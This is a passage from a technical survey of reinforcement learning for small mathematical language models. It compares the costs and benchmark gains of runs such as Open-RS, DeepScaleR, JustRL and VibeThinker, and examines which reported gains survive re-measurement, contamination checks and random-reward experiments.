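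A teacher that can see the solution has little need to stop and reconsider, so it gives low probabilities to the words the student uses to do so. After training, the students checked their work, backtracked and hedged less often, even after accounting for the length of their answers. A larger teacher caused the same damage if it saw the solution, but helped if it did not. Instruction-tuned models, which don't reason at such length, benefited more reliably from self-distillation. Kaur and colleagues suggest this is because seeing the solution didn't reduce the number of points at which those models had more than one plausible way to continue.

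### Reinforcement learning after SFT

Practitioners often have to decide whether to add reinforcement learning to a model that has already been through SFT. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports a controlled comparison on tasks that require structured output, in which headroom, the gap between the model's score and the best possible one, was not enough on its own to make GRPO worthwhile.

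The same is probably true in mathematics, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers, and a model with a low average score can still produce few of them.

SFT can raise or lower the number of mixed groups, so a higher score after SFT doesn't guarantee a higher score after reinforcement learning. Ordinary SFT concentrates on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability, which can distort what it had already learned. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) weights each token's loss by the probability that the model gave it before SFT began. A token with a probability of 0.01 then contributes 0.05 to the loss at the start instead of 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.09 instead of 0.1. Models trained this way scored up to 9.6 points higher after reinforcement learning than models that had gone through other forms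 of SFT. However, they learn less from tokens that are new to them, which matter most in an unfamiliar subject. A second version uses a different weighting to reduce this problem.

Before paying for a run, a developer can sample eight answers to each of a few hundred problems and count the problems that get both correct and incorrect answers. This requires a few thousand answers, fewer than the run by He and colleagues generated in two steps.

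## Gains in mathematics, from a $42 run to 11,500 GPU-hours

Most of the well-known mathematics runs on small models start from the same checkpoint, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, so their gains can be compared across budgets. The runs below range from one that cost $42 to one that took about 11,500 GPU-hours. The cheapest runs in *Tina* and *PocketRL* cost even less. Larger budgets generally brought larger gains, but the highest scores belong to models whose developers also put a lot of work into SFT on teacher answers.

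### Open-RS

Dang and Ngo released their Open-RS models in March 2025. They limited each run to 24 hours on four A40 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, which they price at $42.

The researchers put much of their effort into choosing the training problems. From a public collection of 59,029 questions, they kept those with a boxed final answer. They then used the distilled model to remove trivial questions and a 7-billion-parameter model to remove noisy ones, which left 18,615. The first run used only these problems. The other two runs used 7,000 problems: 3,000 from this set, 3,000 from a second collection filtered in a similar way, and 1,000 from the easier part of that second collection.

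| | Length limit (tokens) | Reward | Step | AMC23 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | | | | 62.9% | 82.8% | 28.8% |
| Run 1, hard problems | 4,096 | correctness and format | 100 | 70.0% | 83.8% | 30.0% |
| Run 2, mixed problems | 3,584 | correctness and format | 50 | 80.0% | 85.4% | 30.0% |
| Run 3, mixed problems | 3,584 | length-scaled correctness and format | 50 | 72.5% | 84.4% | 46.7% |

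All three runs improved within 50 to 100 steps. The first two then declined after 150 to 200 steps and began to mix languages. The first run's model fell below 60% on AMC23 and to 80% on MATH-500. In the third run, Dang and Ngo added an instruction to reply only in English, but the model still began mixing languages after 200 steps. They blame the multilingual starting checkpoint and the short length limit.

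The best checkpoints came early, before training had used much of the data or the budget. One pass through the 18,615 problems would have taken about 1,500 steps, so each step used about 12 problems and 75 answers. By step 50, the second and third runs had used about 600 of their 7,000 problems. The first run took the full 24 hours to complete 500 steps, so 50 steps at the same speed would cost about $4.

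The paper's abstract reports its two best results together, 80% on AMC23 and 46.7% on AIME 2024, but they come from different models. The model that scored 80% on AMC23 solved 9 of the 30 AIME problems, about the same as the starting checkpoint. The other model solved 14 AIME problems but scored 72.5% on AMC23. Each model gained about 7 points on average across five tests, and about half of that gain came from the one small test on which it did especially well.

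The comparison has two other weaknesses. Dang and Ngo tracked scores on AMC23 and MATH-500 during training and released checkpoints from the early steps where those scores were high. Both tests are also in the final comparison, so part of the released checkpoints' scores can be due to luck. They also took the starting checkpoint's scores from another team, which averaged 16 attempts per problem, but gave their own models only one attempt. On a test with 30 or 40 problems, that difference can shift the result by several points.

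### DeepScaleR and the runs around $1,000 to $4,500

Dang and Ngo also estimated the cost of two other teams' runs on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME cost about $1,088 and averaged 48.9% on the same five tests, while Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL cost about $1,633 and averaged 50.9%. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averages 48.9% before any further training. Starting from a good distilled checkpoint therefore gave about the same score as one of these runs on a model almost five times as large.

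The STILL-3 run started from the distilled model, cost an estimated $2,268, and raised the average by less than 3 points, to 51.6%.

Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepScaleR in early 2025 on about 40,000 problems they had compiled, including AIME problems from 1984 to 2023. The reward was 1 for a correct, properly formatted answer and 0 otherwise. The run took 3,800 A100 GPU-hours and cost $4,500. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, and its five-test average rose from 48.9% to 57.0%.

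To save compute, DeepScaleR's developers began with a low length limit and raised it twice. Hugging Face's *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, a copy of the model card, lists the stages.

| Context limit (tokens) | Steps | Answers per step | GPUs | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0 to 1,040 | 1,024 | 8 | 22.9% to 33% |
| 16,000 | 1,040 to 1,520 | 2,048 | 32 | 33% to 43% |
| 24,000 | from 1,520 | 2,048 | 32 | 38% to 43% |

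The first stage raised the score by 10 points from 22.9%, but the starting model scores 28.8% with a longer limit, so the short limit probably cut off some answers. If so, the first stage mostly taught the model to finish sooner, and its final score was only about 4 points above what the model could already do. The card has no explanation for why the third stage begins 5 points below the end of the second.

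Luo and colleagues estimate that copying DeepSeek-R1's training setup on a 1.5-billion-parameter model would take at least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours, 18 times as many as they used, but nobody ran that experiment. The estimated saving depends on both starting from a distilled model and lengthening the answers in stages, so it doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

Cost estimates can differ a lot even for the same run. Dang and Ngo estimate that DeepScaleR cost $3,629. They assume eight GPUs running for 240 hours, which is about half the GPU-hours that Luo and colleagues report, and a higher price per hour.

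### JustRL: the same settings for 4,380 steps

By late 2025, some training recipes for small models had grown to eight or nine stages, with changing length limits, penalties and batch sizes. In *JustRL*, He and colleagues tested whether any of this was necessary. They kept the settings fixed throughout the run of about 11,500 GPU-hours described earlier.

| Test | Before | DeepScaleR | JustRL |
|---|---|---|---|
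| AIME 2024 | 29.9% | 40.2% | 52.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.4% | 28.7% | 38.8% |
| AMC23 | 63.8% | 73.8% | 91.0% |
| MATH-500 | 84.9% | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 46.0% | 52.8% | 68.0% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 13.4% | 19.0% | 22.0% |
| Average of all nine tests | 37.7% | 44.9% | 54.9% |

These results are more convincing than those of Open-RS, because the model improved on all nine tests and He and colleagues averaged scores over 32 attempts per problem on the small tests. Small differences still deserve little weight. He and colleagues report the model's AIME 2024 score as 58% at the end of the training curve, 55% in the ablations and 52.6% in the final results. Their nine-test average is 54.5% in the conference abstract and 54.9% in the paper.

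JustRL gained 17.2 points on average and DeepScaleR gained 7.2, so JustRL achieved 2.4 times the gain with about three times the GPU-hours. ProRL-V2, a multi-stage recipe, averaged 53.1%, which supports the claim that a simple recipe can do as well as a complicated one.

The paper's table of token budgets is less reliable. Its figures are upper limits based on the maximum context length, and its 2.2 billion tokens for DeepScaleR is too low even as an upper limit. The same row lists 1,750 steps, 128 problems per step and 8 answers per problem. That makes 1.8 million answers, or 14 billion tokens at the lowest context length of 8,000. Using the stages from the model card, which had 16 answers per problem after the first stage, raises the upper limit to about 36 billion. JustRL's upper limit of about 140 billion is therefore about 4 times DeepScaleR's, whereas the table implies 64 times. The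 smaller ratio also fits the GPU-hours much better.

### Why JustRL stayed stable

Open-RS and JustRL started from the same model, but Open-RS got worse after 200 steps, while JustRL kept improving for 4,000. Their settings differed in many ways.

| | Open-RS | JustRL |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on answer length (tokens) | 3,584 or 4,096 | about 15,000 |
| Answers per step | about 75 | 2,048 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
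| Reward | correctness and format | correctness |
| KL penalty | yes | no |
| Clipping range | symmetric | 0.8 to 1.28 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶, then falling | 10⁻⁶ throughout |

The limit on answer length probably mattered most. JustRL's first answers averaged about 8,000 tokens, twice Open-RS's limit, so Open-RS probably gave no reward to many answers that would have been correct with more tokens.

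The number of answers per step may also have mattered. If about half of all groups are uniform, as He and colleagues assume, Open-RS learned from about six problems per step and JustRL from about 128. With six problems, a few misleading rewards can determine the direction of an update. The learning rates were similar, so Open-RS made updates of similar size from much noisier information.

JustRL's higher temperature and wider upper clipping limit help keep answers varied. Late in training, entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 with no steady drift. Right answers earned +1 and wrong answers −1, and the average reward rose from about −0.6 to +0.4, so the solve rate on the training problems rose from about 20% to 70%. Many groups therefore still contained both right and wrong answers at the end.

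He and colleagues say they cannot isolate which of their choices made the recipe work. Their two ablations, the length penalty and the more forgiving verifier described earlier, show only which changes can make it worse. Accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% and 45% instead of 55%. The three runs separated only after about 2,000 steps, so a team that can afford only 500 would see no difference between these recipes. Short trials are therefore a poor way to choose settings for a long run.

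He and colleagues suggest that a strict verifier may force the model to be more precise, or may give it more to learn from by leaving fewer groups of answers with perfect scores. The second explanation fits GRPO, which learns from reward differences within a group, but some of the extra differences would reflect formatting rather than mathematics.

JustRL's stability also doesn't seem to be typical. The MiniCPM RL Team, which developed a later recipe called JustRL II, found that small models trained on long answers often improve for a while and then get worse. The team blames training data containing problems with wrong labels or unsuitable difficulty, and the way GRPO gives every token in a very long answer the same advantage. The team rechecked the data and brought back the value model that GRPO had removed.

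### VibeThinker and the current level

The best results come from longer pipelines, in which reinforcement learning is only one stage. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which started from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together took about 3,900 H800 GPU-hours, or $7,800 at $2 an hour.

The developers chose SFT checkpoints by pass@k rather than by accuracy on a single attempt. They regularly measured pass@k during SFT on separate sets of algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics problems, picked the best checkpoint for each subject, and averaged the weights of all four. They wanted a model that could solve a problem in many different ways, so that reinforcement learning would have more correct answers to reinforce. They then trained the merged model with MGPO, first on mathematics and then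 on code. MGPO gives the most weight to problems the model solves about half the time.

The finished model averaged 80.3% on AIME 2024, up from 6.7% for the base model, and 74.4% on AIME 2025, up from 4.3%. The far larger DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% and 70.0%. Xu and colleagues list scores for the base model and the finished model, but not for the SFT checkpoint in between.

VibeThinker-3B followed in June 2026. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming, and used a longer pipeline.

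1. In the first SFT stage, the model trained for five passes on answers from stronger teachers, with several solutions per problem.
2. In the second, it trained for two passes on hard problems with solutions of at least 5,000 tokens. VibeThinker-1.5B had to fail at least about three quarters of its attempts for a problem to count as hard.
3. Reinforcement learning covered mathematics, then code, then science.
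4. The developers collected correct answers from the checkpoints of all three subjects and used them for another round of SFT on a single model.
5. A last stage of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions.

The mathematics stage ended with a phase that shortened the answers. It leaves wrong answers at 0 and moves reward from long correct answers to short ones:

$$
r_i' = 1+0.2\,\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\max_j|s_j-\bar s|},\qquad s_i=\frac{1}{L_i}
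$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of correct answer $i$, and $\bar s$ is the average of $s$ over the correct answers in the group. If three correct answers have 4,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, their rewards become 1.16, 1.04 and 0.80. Their average stays at 1, and even the longest correct answer scores far above a wrong one. The length penalty that hurt JustRL was harsher because it lowered the total reward of long answers, correct or not.

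VibeThinker-3B averaged 94.3% on AIME 2026, 91.4% on AIME 2025 and 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, scored about the same on AIME 2026.

With more computation per problem, the AIME 2026 score rises to 97.1%. The model writes 32 solutions, extracts five key claims from each and tries to refute them. A solution with $v$ unrefuted claims gets a weight of $(v/5)^5$, and the final answer with the largest total weight is chosen. One refuted claim lowers a solution's weight from 1 to 0.33, and two lower it to 0.08. The 97.1% score is not comparable with other models' single-attempt scores.

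By November 2026, an even smaller model had reached the same level. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo et al., 2026) reports 94.0% on AIME 2026 for a model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch for mathematics. Its main teacher was VibeThinker-3B, which generated 5.5 million solutions. At every token, the student was trained to match the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely choices. Before this training, the base model scored 17% on AIME 2026 when prompted to reason.

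Reinforcement learning took only 461 updates over three runs. The learning rate was 10 to 20 times higher than usual, which eventually made training unstable. Prignano and colleagues therefore alternated reinforcement learning with short rounds of SFT on the model's weakest topics, and averaged the weights from before and after each round. For the last run, they also added a value model so that training can penalize a step that ruins a promising solution more than the text around it.

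### The runs side by side

| Run | Starting checkpoint | Training problems | GPU-hours | Cost | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS, run 2 | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 7,000 | 96 (A40) | $42 | 28.8% to 30.0% | 48.9% to 55.7% |
| Open-RS, run 3 | same | 7,000 | 96 (A40) | $42 | 28.8% to 46.7% | 48.9% to 56.3% |
| STILL-3 | same | 30,000 | 1,200 (A100) | $2,268 | 28.8% to 32.5% | 48.9% to 51.6% |
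| DeepScaleR | same | 40,000 | 3,800 (A100) | $4,500 | 28.8% to 43.1% | 48.9% to 57.0% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B, with SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | not reported | 3,900 (H800) | $7,800 | 6.7% to 80.3% | |
| JustRL | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 17,000 | 11,500 (A800) | $12,000 to $22,000, estimated | 29.9% to 52.6% | 37.7% to 54.9% |
| JustRL, second model | OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 17,000 | 11,500 (A800) | same | 58.8% to 69.7% | 56.7% to 64.3% |

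The JustRL averages cover nine tests, so they cannot be compared with the others, which cover five. VibeThinker-3B and Limite 1B are missing because their developers give no comparable cost figures.

In the table, Open-RS scores nearly as high as DeepScaleR at a hundredth of the price. The Open-RS scores come from single attempts by selected checkpoints, so they are weak evidence that the extra $4,458 spent on DeepScaleR was wasted.

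### How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning

Three of these models descend from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so comparing them helps separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek and NVIDIA each trained the base model by SFT on answers from teacher models, and He and colleagues then applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to both resulting models. The scores are for AIME 2024.

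| | Base model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's SFT, then JustRL | 6.7% | 29.9% | 52.6% |
| NVIDIA's SFT, then JustRL | 6.7% | 58.8% | 69.7% |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 6.7% | not reported | 80.3% |

On the first route, SFT and reinforcement learning each added about 23 points. On the second, SFT added 52 points and reinforcement learning 11. NVIDIA's model scored higher before any reinforcement learning than DeepSeek's did after 11,500 GPU-hours of it, and its average over nine tests was also higher (56.7% against 54.9%). The base model's score comes from a different team's evaluation and may be too low, but that would change only the gain credited to SFT.

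Reinforcement learning narrowed the average gap between the two models from 19 points to 9. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model, also reports that large differences between several SFT checkpoints became much smaller after reinforcement learning. The strongest checkpoint's progress levelled off in the last stage.

Other controlled comparisons show smaller gains. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), adding GRPO after SFT raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six tests from 45.3% to 51.7%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's only from 32.5% to 35.1%. The quality of the SFT stage mattered about as much. In the main comparison, SFT designed to keep the model's answers varied raised the score after reinforcement learning from 53.7% to 58.7%.

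*A Practical Two-Stage Recipe for Mathematical LLMs* (2025) tested ten passes of SFT followed by reinforcement learning on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models gained more accuracy, and the long SFT stage did not substantially improve the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Each stage's share is unknown for VibeThinker-3B because its developers disclose neither the total GPU-hours nor an ablation for every stage, as Raschka notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*. Its 94.3% therefore shows what the whole pipeline can achieve, but is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning achieves by itself. The two JustRL runs are better evidence, and they suggest that the gain shrinks as the starting checkpoint improves.

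### What the prices leave out

The largest cost left out of these figures is usually that of producing the starting checkpoint. Open-RS, DeepScaleR and the main JustRL run all began with DeepSeek's distilled model, which is free to download but was trained on answers by DeepSeek-R1. According to the cost table in the VibeThinker-1.5B report, the post-training of DeepSeek-R1 alone took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000.

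Quoted figures also tend to cover only one successful run. The $42 for Open-RS covers one of three runs. He et al. trained two main models at about 11,500 GPU-hours each, and their two ablation runs added at least 6,000 steps. If all four runs went at the speed of the main run, they took about 39,000 GPU-hours in total, more than three times the figure for the best-known model.

Generating the teacher's answers can be another large expense. VibeThinker-1.5B's $7,800 covers training, mostly on public data that other people had already paid to produce. For Limite 1B, the solutions kept after filtering contain about 26 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them with a 3-billion-parameter teacher takes about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, a third of the estimate for the whole JustRL run. Generating the rejected solutions would add to that.

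## Which reported gains survive re-measurement

A model's score can rise after training even if its mathematics has not improved. The rise may come from chance on a small test, a badly measured starting score, earlier exposure to the test problems, or an effect of training that any reward would have produced. A gain counts as real here if none of these four things explains it.

### Chance on 30 or 40 problems

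If a model with true accuracy $p$ gets one attempt at each of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .
$$

The standard error of a single score is 8.9 points for a model at 40% on AIME's 30 problems and 7.2 points for one at 70% on AMC23's 40 problems. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a model with a true accuracy of 40% could easily score anything from 22% to 58% on one AIME. In the first Open-RS run, Dang and Ngo reported a rise on AMC23 from 63% to 70%, which is three more problems and less than one standard error.

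The formula covers chance in both which problems are on the test and which attempts succeed. The choice of problems affects models on the same test in largely the same way, so comparisons between them are affected mostly by variation between attempts. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured that variation by repeating evaluations with different random seeds, the numbers that start the sampling. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Averaging ten runs cuts that error to about 1.5 points, but it does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of problems, which by the formula is almost 7 points for this model. Even a score averaged over 64 attempts is therefore only a rough guide to how the model would do on another 30 problems.

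Other details of the evaluation also affect scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, the AIME 2024 score of an Open-RS model varied by up to 8 points. Changing the sampling temperature moved some models' scores by up to 15 points.

They then tested many released models on the same software and hardware, with sampling settings tuned for each model and ten runs each on AIME and AMC23. The table compares the resulting averages with the scores Dang and Ngo listed.

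| Model | AIME 2024, reported | AIME 2024, re-measured | AMC23, reported | AMC23, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 28.8% | 28.7% | 62.9% | 71.5% |
| Open-RS, run 1 | 30.0% | 28.9% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Open-RS, run 2 | 30.0% | 31.3% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Open-RS, run 3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 72.5% | 69.2% |
| STILL-3 | 32.5% | 34.7% | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 73.6% | 76.2% |

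Almost none of the Open-RS gains survive re-measurement. The reported AIME 2024 score of 46.7% fell to 29.7%. That drop is nearly four times the spread between runs, so a lucky run probably doesn't explain all of it, and the evaluation set-up may have contributed. On AMC23, the starting checkpoint scored almost 9 points higher than in the original comparison, which removed most of the apparent improvement.

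Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that DeepScaleR is the only one of these models with robust, significant gains across tests. They may slightly understate the evidence for STILL-3, because their main chart compares gains in ten-run averages with the spread of single runs, which vary much more. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages, so it is probably more than sampling luck. Its gain on AIME 2025 is only 1.7 points, though. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on each test, more than three standard errors both times.

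### Starting scores that are too low

Reported starting scores differ most for base models. Chung and Du report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 30.2% on MATH-500 with sampling and 50.0% without, so the gain from the same training run is either 50 points or 30, depending on which score is the baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same base model with tuned settings, which would reduce the gain to about 16 points.

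Some reported gains shrink when re-measured because of the chat template, the markers that software puts around the user's question. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5 base models do much worse on MATH-500 with the template, which they never saw in pre-training. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template, much of its apparent gain only brought it back to the score it got without the template before reinforcement learning. Instruction-tuned models, by contrast, do worse without the template.

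Even a meaningless prompt can raise a model's score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) got a similar gain from a more sensible prompt, by making the model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. Without any training, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, and that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version rose from 36.2% to 60.4%.

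Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and compared the starting scores with those published by the Qwen team or measured by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported much lower starting scores, and several trained models did worse than their own starting checkpoint did when properly evaluated. Some of these comparisons give the untrained model a few worked examples in its prompt and the trained model none. Chandak and colleagues accept that this isn't entirely fair, but argue that training ought to beat a method that costs nothing. (Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*, so the two critiques are not fully independent.)

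This problem affects distilled checkpoints less because they already answer in the expected form. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored between 28.7% and 29.9% on AIME 2024 in three evaluations.

For someone deciding whether to pay for RL fine-tuning, the right baseline is the best score the model can reach without it, using ordinary changes to the prompt and sampling settings. Finding that score takes a few evaluation runs.

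### Test problems the model has seen

Pre-training data comes largely from the web, where test problems often appear with their solutions. To check whether models had been trained on such problems, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave them only the first part of each problem and let them continue. For example, given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, which was whether 2²⁴ is a perfect n-th power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question.

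The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing 60% of it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The sharp drop on the tests from 2025 is the most telling part, since a model that was merely good at guessing how problems end would have guessed some of those endings too. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included many of the older test problems. (The AMC set here has 83 problems, not 40, and a mix-up between the two versions might explain why published AMC scores for the same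 model differ so much.)

Contamination also raises the starting score, so it inflates a gain only if training makes the model better at retrieving answers it has memorized. A simple check is to compare gains on AIME 2024 with gains on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than Qwen2.5. The differences below come from the averages that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured.

| Trained model | Starting checkpoint | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
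|---|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | same | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | same | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | same | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |

The two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 and nothing on AIME 2025. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would developers choosing settings based on AIME 2024 scores. AIME 2025 may also be too hard for these models. Oat-Zero, which Liu and colleagues trained, raised its starting checkpoint's score on MinervaMath from 17.3% to 34.4%, and Qwen could reproduce almost none of those problems, so memorized test problems can't account for all of Oat-Zero's gains.

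Wu, Zhang and colleagues also trained models on problems that nobody could have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often have many decimals, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost always be 0. They used partial credit instead:

$$
r = 1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)
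$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 earns about 0.75, and one that is off by 1% earns just under 0.5.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 arithmetic problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for five-step and ten-step expressions. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on both. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding the worse answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a gain without memorized problems. But long arithmetic is a narrow skill, and the experiment doesn't show how much of a gain on competition problems is real.

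### Rewards that carry no information

That experiment used random rewards because of a surprising result from Shao and colleagues, who had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only how they assigned the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 | 78.5% |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 | 76.5% |
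| A wrong answer that the untrained model favored | +24.1 | 73.5% |
| Chance, with probability one half | +21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 | 63.2% |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They still raised the score by 15 to 20 points when only one answer in a thousand received a reward.

The low starting score explains part of the reported gains. Measured from the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the same model, the gain was about 6 points with random rewards and about 14 with correct ones, and there was no gain from rewarding any boxed answer. These gains are approximate because different teams measured the starting and final scores.

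Random rewards can change a model because the clipping in GRPO's formula makes it more likely to do whatever it already tends to do. GRPO's advantages average zero, so without clipping, random rewards would raise a token's probability about as often as they lower it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 and a clipping width of 0.2. If its probability falls below 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. The matching upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks increases and the token's probability rises on average. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, so the effects of the two limits roughly cancel.

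Shao and colleagues tested this by removing the clip, in one case by making only one update per batch of rollouts. Without clipping, performance rose or fell by chance instead of improving consistently. They left the exact mechanism open in 2025, but in their February 2026 revision they attribute the improvement to this clipping bias.

Researchers agree less about which habit training strengthens. Shao and colleagues point to "code reasoning". Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, which the model could not run, so it also made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, over 90% of answers contained code. When the researchers withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer improved accuracy. Rewarding wrong answers still worked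 as well as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues think the habit is recalling memorized solutions, which would explain why random rewards failed on new arithmetic problems. They also found that the model's answers changed less during training on MATH-500 than on RandomCalculation. This is weaker evidence, because the tasks are so different that the gap could have many causes. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorization shortcuts.

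The two accounts are compatible. Some of Qwen's answers to truncated problems included valid Python, as they would if Qwen had learned the problems together with worked solutions in code. But it seems to have learned more than the answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped using code when they rewrote the same problem with a different story.

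*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy, which fits the clipping account. It also warns that low entropy can lock a model into poor solutions. The paper suggests that its training problems were not in Qwen's training data, because the datasets are not among the sources that the Qwen team lists. This is weak evidence, since problems can also get in through ordinary web pages.

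Random rewards help smaller models less. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with them only after about 100 steps, and gained just 4.9 points on AMC. They also help less on new problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On AIME 2025, correct rewards were clearly ahead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Setlur and Kumar likewise report that spurious or self-generated rewards have not shown promising results on the hard competitions AIME and HMMT.

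### Other model families

Most of these oddities involve Qwen, so results on other models are a useful check. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards, while uninformative rewards left its score flat or lowered it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about 7 points, and only from informative rewards.

These gains are less impressive when compared with a fair starting score. OLMo2-7B began at 9.0%, but a version with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning scored 21.4%, only 3 points below the model trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the gain may again come from learning to answer in the right format.

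A newer model in the same family improved on a harder test. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the average score of the base model Olmo 3 7B on AIME 2025. Most of the improvement came from problems the base model could already solve some of the time.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a language model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during pre-training. This worked on very early checkpoints and often did as well as SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on something peculiar to Qwen's training data.

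### The gains that remain

DeepScaleR has the best independent support. Its gain of about 8 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is well beyond what sampling luck would produce, the starting score is sound, and the 2025 problems are newer than the base model. DeepScaleR lacks a matching run with random rewards, but 8 points on AIME 2025 is more than Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from any uninformative reward, and such rewards worked best on that model. On AIME 2024, however, the $4,500 run raised the score by about 8 points rather than the reported 14.

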